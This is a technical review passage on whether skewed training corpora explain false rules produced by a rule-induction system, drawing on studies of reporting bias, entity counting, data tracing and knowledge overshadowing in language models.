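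*PRIMO* includes a case study with more of Orion's output. For a premise about political parties, Orion produced "is the legislative body of" once and "is the upper house of" three times. For a premise about transit stops, it produced "is a subway station on", "is a major part of" and "is served by". Legislatures appeared only under the political premise, which looks more like a skew within political topics than one across the corpus. But two premises are little evidence, and the three "upper house" outputs shouldn't be counted separately, because the task was to build a chain of rules, and Orion may simply repeat a phrase once it enters the chain.

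*PRIMO* attributes Orion's mistakes partly to a lack of information about entity types. The subway hypothesis was wrong because the stop was a bus stop. PRIMO's system, which receives the types in its prompt, avoided that mistake, but it also uses different models and training text. The published comparisons vary model size and training on human feedback but include no version without types, so they can't isolate the effect of the types.

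Missing types and a skewed mix can together explain an error. If the text has more about subway stations than bus stops, and the system has no information about which kind of stop it has been given, it will tend towards answers that fit subway stations. Once the prompt specifies a bus stop, only the bus-stop term remains in the sum over types, so the mix of stops in the text no longer matters.

### Other causes that would look the same

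The stilted wording of the premises could have produced both rules. Orion's phrase model never receives the premise, so the wording can only affect the rules through the pairs of names that the pair model proposes. "The politician of Y" suggests that Y has one politician, presumably its leader. If the pair model proposes founding presidents and their countries, such as Atatürk and Turkey, "was the founder and president of" is close to literally true of those pairs.

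"Instance" has a second sense in law, as in "court of first instance", the court that hears a case first. A premise with that word might lead the pair model to courts and other state bodies, and from there to legislatures. This is speculation, but a list of the pairs behind the lower-house rule would show whether it is right.

The search for pairs can also create a skew. Cui and Chen ran it with 120 beam groups (parallel searches that a penalty pushes towards different results), so a rule probably rests on about 120 pairs. These are the most probable pairs, not a random sample, and the most probable names tend to be famous.

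Suppose that a model knows 10,000 politicians, of whom 500 are founders, and gives the founders 5% of its total probability, which matches their share in the world. Ten famous founders have 0.4% each, while each of the 9,500 politicians who are not founders has only 0.01%. The 120 most probable names then include the ten famous founders, with 4% of the total probability, and 110 non-founders, with 1.1%. Founders therefore account for 78% of the weight behind the rule. With the phrase probabilities from the earlier example, "founder and president" ranks well ahead, even though the model gives founders the correct share overall. The numbers are contrived, because real politics has plenty of famous non-founders, but an auditor who only counted the corpus would miss an effect like this.

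Chance can also change the strength of the rule if a few pairs have most of the weight. If 5% of politicians are founders, a random sample of ten has about a 9% chance of including at least two. Two founders in ten would raise the rule's strength from 0.035 to 0.108. An auditor could check for this by running the extraction again with different pairs.

Cui and Chen's further training of BART could also have produced the false rule, because it used only sentences with one or two named entities. This filter would keep "Ana Silva was the founder and president of Alder Ltd" but remove "She sat in parliament for twenty years". It could therefore have increased the share of founders even if BART's original training text had the right mix.

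### What writers leave unsaid

A false rule can also come from text in which every type of person appears in the right proportion. Writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, which researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes two examples from Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 study of the effect. Texts may seldom mention that grass is green, because everyone knows it, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

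The plane crashes are a case of imbalance, since the text contains too many events of one type. The grass is different, because the text may mention grass often enough and still omit its usual colour. The share of a property in the text depends on two things:

share in the text ∝ share in the world × chance that a writer mentions it

Suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green. If writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow bananas and 20% of the green ones, the text contains 9 mentions of yellow bananas and 20 of green ones. A model that learned only which words occur together would predict that 69% of bananas are green.

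The same could happen with politicians. Most politicians have sat in some assembly, and a writer who has called someone a politician may not bother to add this, but is more likely to mention that the person founded a party. Suppose that, in the earlier example, founders keep their true share of 5%, but the probability of "was elected to the parliament of" falls to 0.02 for everyone because writers so often leave it out. That phrase then scores 0.02, lower than the 0.035 for "was the founder and president of". Leaving out a fact changes P(h | t), whereas an uneven mix changes P(t | p), so adding more text about ordinary politicians won't help much if that text also omits the ordinary facts.

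Colour is convenient for studying reporting bias because people can say what colour an object really is. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested models such as BERT and RoBERTa with sentences like "The ___ banana is tasty". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues point out that Shwartz and Choi took the correct colours from word pairs in Wikipedia, which has the same reporting bias as other text. They instead asked people for the colours. To look for the bias in the text itself, they searched Wikipedia and the Google Books collection for short sequences in which a colour word comes before the name of an object.

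Checking the politician rule against Wikidata or Wikipedia could give too high a count of founders among politicians, because both sources favour notable people, as the training text does. An official register of elected members would be a better starting point, though someone would still have to research the members' careers.

Reporting bias makes it especially hard to learn how common something is. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that this bias makes likely and unlikely events harder to tell apart, because texts report so many unusual ones. The politician rule involves this kind of difference, since a politician can found a party but few do.

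Earlier studies found that smaller models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) extended this work by testing much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects. The results suggested that larger models can overcome bias that comes from words appearing side by side. A likely reason is that a large enough corpus contains statements that bananas are yellow. Hardly any text contains a statement that a particular backbencher never founded anything, so the result for colours may not carry over to politicians.

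Later work on other tasks is less encouraging. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) concerns models trained on images with captions. People's captions leave out much of what a model would need to learn to reason about a scene. Larger models and more data of the same kind did not improve the reasoning, though much larger scales still might. Asking caption writers to include the missing information showed promise.

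*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. Across versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size, but the preference for popular answers did not shrink. The correlation that measures this preference stayed between −0.82 and −0.89, where 0 would mean no relation to popularity. In a test that included stronger models, it was between −0.52 and −0.65 for GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and −0.41 for o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Newer models have since replaced all four. The results suggest that scale alone may not remove the influence of a skewed corpus, but they don't show that the corpus caused the preference, because the study compared models, not training texts.

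### Counts that would test each explanation

The explanations call for different counts.

| Possible cause | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Too many founders among politicians | Founders' share of the politicians in the text, and of the sentences about politicians | Founders' share of the politicians in an official register |
| Too many political entities overall | Each entity type's share of all mentions | How often each type appears in Orion's rules for many unrelated premises |
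| Reporting bias | How often the text states each fact about a fixed list of politicians | The facts that are true of those politicians |
| Orion's choice of pairs | Founders' share of the weight among the pairs | Founders' share of the sentences about politicians |

For the politician rule, founders and presidents need separate counts. Many politicians become president of something, but far fewer are founders, so a combined count of "founders or presidents" could be high even if founders alone were no more common than usual. The count should also cover another profession, such as scientists. If the text describes scientists as founders just as often, but Orion produces the rule only for politicians, the frequency of founders can't be the whole explanation.

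"Too high" is harder to define for the lower-house rule. An auditor could in principle list all the politicians in a country and count how many founded something, but no list of everything in the world exists from which to calculate the proper share of political entities. The prediction about unrelated premises is easier to test. An auditor could run all 155 premises in Cui and Chen's benchmark and count how many produce a rule about a legislature. If only the political premises and the vague premise "is an instance of" do, a general excess of political entities is a poor explanation, and the pairs behind "is an instance of" are worth examining more closely.

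If founders are overrepresented in the sentences that Cui and Chen selected for further training but not in BART's original corpus, the error came from how Orion was built, and we can infer little about BART from it.

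## Comparing errors with counts in the training text

To check whether a corpus misrepresents the share of politicians who are founders, a researcher has to find the mentions of people, work out whom each one refers to, sort the people into types, and compare the share of founders with the share among real politicians. A mistake at any step can make the text seem skewed when it isn't, or hide a real skew.

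### Working out whom the text mentions

The simplest way to count mentions of something in the training text is to search for its name as a string of characters. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with this method using the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A writer may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city or the animal. Searching for the full name therefore misses many mentions, and searching for the shorter names also returns text about other things.

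Entity linking software instead matches each mention to an entry in a database such as Wikidata, using the surrounding words. Coreference resolution works out which name a word like "she" stands for. Gottesman and colleagues combined both techniques with Wikipedia's own hyperlinks to label the mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia. They retrieved passages about 1,000 test entities and had a language model judge whether each passage mentioned the right entity. When they searched using the labels, more than 97% of the passages did, however many they retrieved. The figure fell to 84% for a search by exact name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included nicknames.

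Linking is slow, though. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end processors. OLMo 2, an open model whose training text is public, learned from roughly 1,100 times as many tokens, which would take about 15 years to label at the same speed. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tried entity recognition on Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus, but found no software that was both fast and precise enough. It went back to searching for every known name of an entity and adding up the hits. A compressed index cut the time for 100 entities from 20 hours to 20 minutes.

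Recognition errors distort the measured shares most when they affect one type more than another. Suppose that founders account for 10% of the mentions of politicians in a text. If the software recognises 90% of the founders' mentions but only 60% of the others, because founders are better known, it will report the founders' share as 14%. An auditor can check for this by labelling a few hundred passages by hand for each type.

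### Types, units and baselines

Once the software has linked a mention, a researcher can look up its type in the database. Wikidata, for instance, lists people's occupations. But many local politicians have no entry, so the software has to infer their type from the sentence. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) tested seven systems on this task, and most did worse on rare entities. The best system scored 45.22 out of 100 on the rarest group and 53.84 on the most common.

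The groups differed in phrase length as well as frequency. The rarest phrases averaged almost 12 tokens, and the most common were as short as "the film". Deshmukh and colleagues also estimated frequency from Google hits, whose rank correlation with actual counts in BookCorpus was only 0.58. Still, if typing software misses obscure politicians more often than famous ones, it will inflate the founders' share, which is the skew the auditor is looking for.

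The unit of counting also matters, since founders can make up a much larger share of the sentences about politicians than of the politicians themselves. To count co-occurrences, the researcher has to decide how close two names must be. Two names in the same document may be unrelated, but counting by sentence misses facts spread over several sentences.

Researchers often take the actual shares of men and women in each occupation from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) uses these figures as the baseline for Wikipedia and Reddit. The figures describe people who work in the United States today, but Wikipedia also covers people from the past and from other countries. Part of any gap between Wikipedia and the figures may therefore reflect history accurately.

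With shares for the world, the text and the model, an auditor can split the model's exaggeration into two factors:

model odds / world odds = (text odds / world odds) × (model odds / text odds)

Suppose that women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but make up 25% of its members in the text and 15% in the model's output. The odds that a member is a woman are then 0.67, 0.33 and 0.18. The text halves the real odds, and the model roughly halves them again. Balancing the text would address only the first halving.

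### Searching an open corpus

Two widely used tools, WIMBD (short for "What's In My Big Data?") and infini-gram, search open corpora for exact strings, though only infini-gram is case-sensitive. Both can find text that contains "was the founder and president of", but someone has to read or classify the results to determine whether the founder was a politician.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a model's answer instead. It finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data of an OLMo model, including the data from later stages of training, and shows the documents that contain them. Tracing a typical answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

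*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) explains the steps while describing a similar tool. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest string starting there that occurs in the corpus. It scores each string by multiplying the frequencies of its words, which favours long strings and unusual words, then retrieves documents for the strings it keeps. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping strings, and the merged string may not occur in the corpus. For example, if one document contains "Merkel was the founder" and another contains "the founder and president of", a reader could conclude from the display that a single document described Merkel as the founder and president of something.

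Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank for the true source was 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than that of a rival method based on overlapping fingerprints. Every changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrasing an ordinary sentence would presumably have the same effect.

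Matches may also fall outside the decision, the part of the answer an auditor would care about most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by OLMo 2 and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than explanations, so this doesn't show that the model copied less when deciding, but it does leave an auditor with little matched text from the decisions to examine.

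### Tracing by influence

Influence methods can link a prediction to a training passage even when the two share no words. Training on a passage moves each of the model's internal weights slightly up or down. TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compares this change with the one that would make a given prediction more likely, and ranks passages by how closely the two match. The researchers applied it to models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored all 365 million passages in C4, a corpus of web text. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the corpus, and the method needs access to the model's weights.

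TrackStar returns a ranked list of passages, which suits a question such as where a model learned Dante's birthplace. A false rule about politicians is harder to trace because, if an imbalance caused it, the influence is spread over a huge number of sentences, each of which may be true and unremarkable. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* makes a similar objection to influence methods in general, that they estimate the effect of single examples and don't provide an abstract explanation. An auditor could add up the scores for all the passages about founders and compare the total with that for other politicians. But tracing tools can only return text that exists, so they can't return the sentences about backbenchers that are missing from the training text.

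### How often the text states a fact

The first large counts, from 2022 and 2023, covered single facts rather than types, and the models are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) linked the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text and counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

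The counts were noisy. In a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of that information. The pairing of entities still mattered, because counting documents with only one entity no longer predicted accuracy for questions whose two entities rarely appeared together.

Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators could read the relevant text, so the result shows only that the questions weren't confusing, not that they would be equally easy to guess for a model trained on no text about the answers.

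The retraining check is stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had had few. The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall. Comparing the two models on questions whose documents stayed in the corpus would have shown how much of the drop was due to the shorter training. But shorter training alone can't easily explain a large drop concentrated on the well-documented questions.

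This experiment shows that a model needs text about a fact to learn it. The diagnosis of the politician rule depends on a different effect, in which true text about some politicians leads a model to make false claims about others.

### Choosing the more familiar word

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, came closer to that by studying errors. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the Pile, the open corpus it was trained on. For each possible answer to a fact, they counted the documents that contained both the subject and that answer.

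| Sentence | Correct answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by ___ | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| La Promesse was created in ___ | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in ___ | Detroit (19) | London (246) |

In 38% of its errors, GPT-J preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. The share was 0% when the correct answer was the word that appeared most often with the subject, and 95% when it was among the rarest. Much of this rise is unavoidable, because no wrong answer can be more frequent than the most frequent word, and nearly every wrong answer is more frequent than the rarest. Interpreting the 38% requires knowing how often a plausible wrong answer chosen at random would also be more frequent than the correct one. This kind of frequency can't explain the other 62% of errors.

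Kang and Choi also tested a method that doesn't use the model. From the possible answers for the relation, it always picks the one that appears most often with the subject in the training text. This was right about 60% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-J when it chose from the same answers. Following frequency is therefore a good strategy on average, which helps to explain why models learn it.

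*Measuring Causal Effects* tries to get from such correlations to causes without retraining. The researchers drew a graph of what they thought influences what, from events in the world to sentences in the corpus to the model's answer. The graph determines which other variables, Z, they have to hold constant to estimate the effect of X on Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

In one test, X was whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject in the text, and Y was whether the model gives that answer. The test compared this answer with the next most frequent one for the same subject and sentence. Some sentences deliberately expressed a different relation. For example, a model that completes both "Safari is a product of ___" and "Safari was sold to ___" with "Apple" is probably ignoring the verb.

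| Effect on the model's answer, in percentage points | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is the subject's most frequent companion | 18.54 | 19.81 |
| Answer is the phrase's most frequent companion | 12.42 | 9.27 |
| The exact sentence appears in the text | 2.95 | 4.14 |

The second row is the most relevant to false rules about types, because it covers answers that go with a phrase regardless of the subject. The estimates are causal only if the graph includes everything that affects both the counts and the answers, and the researchers say they can't test whether it does. For instance, the term that appears most often with a subject may also tend to appear in the first sentence of an article, and that position, rather than the count, could be affecting the model's answers.

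### False inferences and familiar conclusions

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied errors in inferences, which resemble open rules. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers replaced such premises with random ones, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were between 1.9 and 2.2 times as likely to accept a false inference if they rated its conclusion as true on its own.

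Word frequency had a similar effect. When the names were replaced by labels such as "location X", the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the premise used a rarer expression than the conclusion.

McKenna and colleagues attribute both effects to pretraining, and LLaMA and PaLM had no later training, which supports this. But they didn't count anything in the training text. They determined which conclusions were familiar by asking the models, and took word frequencies from Google's collection of books. The study therefore links errors to what a model accepts and to how common words are in English generally, not to counts from the model's own training text.

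The names in an example can affect whether a language model accepts a valid inference, which is a risk for anyone who extracts rules from examples. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the valid inferences with their original names, 66.5% when the researchers substituted random rare names, and 55.3% when they substituted random common ones. Common names seem to interfere most with a model's ability to recognize valid inferences.

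### Gender and occupation in the same corpus

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made the kind of comparison that Cui and Chen's diagnosis requires, but for gender instead of founders. They used WIMBD to retrieve up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the occupation. They then had OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma, generate roughly a million texts from neutral, positive and negative openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …".

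In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women's share of most occupations was below their real share. The model's output correlated strongly with the corpus but was more lopsided. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even split in the corpus (75 to 25) and 35 points from one in the output.

Differences in how the texts were counted may explain part of the extra 10 points. In the corpus, a sentence with both "he" and "she" counted towards both genders, but Thaler and colleagues discarded any generated text that mentioned both. Discarding mixed texts can make a majority look larger, because if most of the people are men, a text about several people is more likely to be all male than all female. The corpus count can also be wrong, because a pronoun may refer to someone else in the sentence, as in "He thanked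 the nurse".

After further training on example conversations, OLMo 7B portrayed women in more balanced proportions, and a version then trained on people's preferences over-represented them in most occupations. Yet male words outnumbered female ones in the preference data, with an imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the contrast between the two. If so, predicting a model's bias from a simple count of the words in such data can give the wrong direction.

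Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a clearer mismatch in OLMo 3. They asked for stories about people in 15 occupations without giving a gender. The model made the characters women more often than women hold those jobs in the US, except in the most male-dominated occupations. Training on example conversations multiplied the base model's odds of writing a female character by 2.31, which would raise a share of 50% to about 70%. After the last stage of training, the odds were 3.14 times the base model's.

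The example conversations contain 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain such a shift. When the conversations mention the 15 occupations, they mostly refer to men, so counts by occupation would have predicted a shift in the opposite direction. The female skew may have started in the pretraining corpus, because the base model already showed it for nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, but they did not count words in that corpus. Their result is therefore evidence against explaining the later shift by simple counts, but it does not settle how the base model's skew relates to the pretraining text.

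### What else changes with frequency

An entity that appears often in the training text is usually also famous, so articles about it may be longer and clearer, and answers to questions about it may be easier to guess. A count alone doesn't show which of these factors improves a model's answers.

He et al. dealt with much of this problem by asking about the same fact in both directions. For example, OLMo 2 accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. Across four symmetric relations, including marriage and shared borders, the larger OLMo 2 model accepted facts more readily when the more frequent name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. Since both versions state the same fact, its difficulty can't explain the gap.

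However, He and colleagues tested only true statements, so a model that answers yes to any statement beginning with a famous name would produce the same pattern. They also counted names in an earlier version of Dolma, while OLMo 2 was trained mainly on a newer mix of text.

Gottesman and colleagues directly compared fame with text counts in models they had trained on their labelled Wikipedia. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page. But frequency didn't explain everything, because the model forgot some very frequent facts during training and learned some rare ones. For frequent facts, correct answers were also slightly more common when the text used full names rather than words such as "he", so the quality of the mentions may matter too.

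How often a name appears in the training text can also help predict the correct answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's corpus and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that chose the more frequent name would wrongly choose France. But across 215 countries and territories, the correlation between log mentions and log area was 0.62, so choosing the more frequent name would often give the right answer.

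Chan and colleagues examined versions of OLMo 2 saved during training, at four sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The models that relied on frequency did so early in training. Later, models tended to pick the country named first or last in the question, and later still the larger country, although not every model went through every phase. A skew in the corpus may therefore affect a half-trained or small model much more than a finished large one. An auditor who finds a match between counts and errors in a small model should repeat the test on the model that people use.

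### A count for the politician rule

Most of these studies counted entities or pairs of entities, and the two that counted a class of people looked at gender. None counted founders among politicians, but part of that count is now feasible. Cui and Chen took the sentences for Orion's further training from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and Gottesman and colleagues have labeled the entities in English Wikipedia with Wikidata identifiers. An auditor could select the people Wikidata lists as politicians, mark those it also lists as founders, and count the passages about each group. Keeping only sentences with one or two named entities would roughly reproduce the selection for Orion.

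The edition of Wikipedia would be different, and Wikidata's information about obscure politicians is incomplete. Even so, a skew as large as 40% against a true share of 5% should be visible. If founders made up 6% of the passages, Cui and Chen's explanation would be doubtful, at least for this part of the training text.

### Models with unpublished training text

The developers of the leading models don't publish their corpora, so nobody outside can run these counts on the text behind an error in Claude, GPT or Gemini. An open corpus can stand in for some purposes. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five corpora, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. A fact that is rare in one large collection of web text is probably rare in another. But two corpora in which the same facts are rare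 may still differ in the share of founders among politicians, and the comparison didn't cover licensed or machine-written text that a developer may have added since.

Another option is to look for the same false rule in a fully open model and trace it to that model's training text. The cause found there would be only weak evidence about the cause in a closed model, because the gender results suggest that even two models from the same institute can differ widely. The base version of OLMo 7B under-represented women in most occupations, and the base version of OLMo 3 over-represented them. Some of this reversal may come from the tests, because the prompts differed as well as the training text.

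## Changing the training data to test the cause

A match between a model's errors and a skew in its training text is only a correlation. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the founders' share of the text, training the model on it and checking whether the error changes.

The ideal experiment would train the same model on several corpora that differ only in their mix of entity types, then extract rules from each copy. For the politician rule, founders could account for 5% of the sentences about politicians in one corpus and 10%, 20% and 40% in others. The number and length of sentences about politicians would stay the same, as would all other text. Using the phrase probabilities from the earlier invented example, the strength of the rule should rise from about 0.035 to 0.059, 0.108 and 0.206, while the rule linking the same phrase to dentists should hardly change in strength.

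Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but several teams have carried out parts of it.

### Retraining a short stretch

Training a large model many times from scratch is expensive, so in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated only short stretches of training. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 from early in its training, edited the next batch of text and continued training on it.

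In one test, researchers targeted facts the model had just learned, such as the capital of a country. They replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both the subject and the answer, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the total. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. The model failed to learn the targeted facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned the subject or the answer, between 17.3% and 43.7% of the batch. Counting only documents that contain both can therefore leave out part of what teaches a model a fact.

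Nadkarni and colleagues ran each of these conditions five times, because repeating the same training on the same text produced slightly different models. They attribute this to how the work is spread across processors. An experiment on founders would need repeated runs for the same reason.

### When a frequent fact suppresses a rarer one

The experiments closest to Cui and Chen's diagnosis concern knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent fact suppresses a rarer one that shares part of its wording. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five models on invented facts, so that the answers could not have come from earlier training. They made one kind of fact 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as common as another.

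*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, gives an example of such a training set. Five events are in Dubai and a sixth is in Istanbul. All six questions begin with the same words and differ only in the event they describe. If the trained model answers "Dubai" for the sixth event, the frequent answer has overshadowed the rare one.

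The main measure is the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

RR is the recall rate, the share of questions about the frequent facts for which the model gives the correct, frequent answer. HR is the hallucination rate, the share of questions about the rare facts for which it wrongly gives the frequent answer. Suppose a model answers "Dubai" for 80% of the Dubai events and 40% of the Istanbul events. R is then HR/RR = 40/80, or 50%. Without the division by RR, a model that never learned the frequent answer would look resistant to the error. However, R can rise because RR falls, so it helps to report HR separately, as *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) does under the name "absolute overshadowing rate".

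These are some of the relative hallucination rates from the 2024 experiments, in per cent.

| Model and question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, time of an event | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, location of an event | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, gender of a person | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, questions with "not" | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
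| Pythia 410M, time of an event | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Pythia 410M, location of an event | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

The rate rose with the imbalance in every row, although the training text contained the correct answer to every rare question. Zhang and colleagues describe this as over-generalisation, in which the model ignores what distinguishes the rare case and answers from the wording it shares with the common one. For a politician, the shared wording would be "the politician … was the", and only the name would differ. A model that ignored the name would give the answer that fits the average politician in its text, which is how the type-mixture formula predicts a false rule.

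The team also looked for the effect in OLMo 7B, which was trained on ordinary text. When they asked it for outstanding male nurses, its answers included a footballer and a woman. The more common counterpart appeared about 22 times as often as male nurses in the training text. But the team reports only five such prompts, and no cases where a similar imbalance caused no error. In one of the five, about female AI scientists, the count for the rare group was zero, so the training text may have contained nothing to overshadow.

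### A law for popularity, length and size

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each "fact" appeared. They report that they trained these models from scratch, although the appendix describes the work on Llama 2 7B as fine-tuning. They varied one of three quantities at a time and found that the relative hallucination rate followed

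R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is popularity, the number of frequent examples divided by the number of rare ones. L is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing parts, divided by the length of the distinguishing part. S is the number of parameters in the model. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where each line reaches zero.

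Under such a law, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of percentage points. The location questions for Llama 2 in the table above fit this well. The rate rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1, or about 7 points per doubling. At that pace, the rate would be 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, and the measured rates were 59.4% and 67.8%. Other results from 2024 fit less well. On synthetic data, the rate for Pythia 1B jumped from 38.9% to 80.3% between 10:1 and 25:1, then levelled off near 100%.

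Zhang and colleagues illustrate length with the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which the model completed with "Kim Jong Un". They count one distinguishing word, "singer", and six shared ones, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A longer template around the same distinguishing word should make this kind of mistake more likely. Their example uses GPT-4o, an older model, and a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is dead from the start. GPT-4o gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive in a short version of the question and 50% in a longer one. An auditor who tests politicians with a long template and a short name could therefore strengthen the error under study.

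The law fitted to synthetic data also predicted the rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. For example, a prediction of 54% for a true rate of 50% would have a relative error of 8%.

Each set of ordinary sentences contained one rare statement, whatever the ratio, so the error can't have increased because the model had less text about the rare fact. But each task had only ten sets at each ratio, and so only ten rare statements from which to estimate the error rate.

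The lowest ratio in either paper was 2:1, so neither included a balanced condition. Extending the line for Llama 2's location questions to 1:1 would still give a rate of 28%. The line may not hold that far, but a model can confuse two similar facts even when both are equally common. The experiments are better evidence that imbalance increases the error than that balance would remove it.

The training sets were also tiny. The 2025 paper gives the size of the synthetic set as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, and even the larger number is less than 1% of BERT's training text. A real corpus describes politicians in far more varied ways, which might help a model tell them apart.

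### Why a larger model might do worse

Larger models usually make fewer factual errors, so the third formula is surprising. Zhang and colleagues explain it through compression. A larger model is better at finding what many sentences have in common, which helps it apply patterns to new cases. The same ability can lead it to treat a rare case as another example of the frequent pattern.

One of the 2024 experiments supports this explanation. The hallucination rate rose when the team increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small and tends to improve its performance on new cases.

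They also offer a mathematical argument, based on an upper limit for the model's error on the frequent facts:

error ≲ training error + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of frequent examples, and μ falls as L grows. Complexity measures how easily the model could fit random noise, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Raising m from 10 to 1,000 makes the last term ten times smaller. The argument is consistent with the effects of popularity and length, but it treats model size as constant. It also covers only the frequent facts, and a model could in principle improve on those without getting worse on the rare ones.

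The evidence for an effect of size is mixed. These are the percentage rates on synthetic data for five Pythia models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024.

| Pythia model | 10:1 | 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| 410M | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| 1B | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| 1.4B | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| 2.8B | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |

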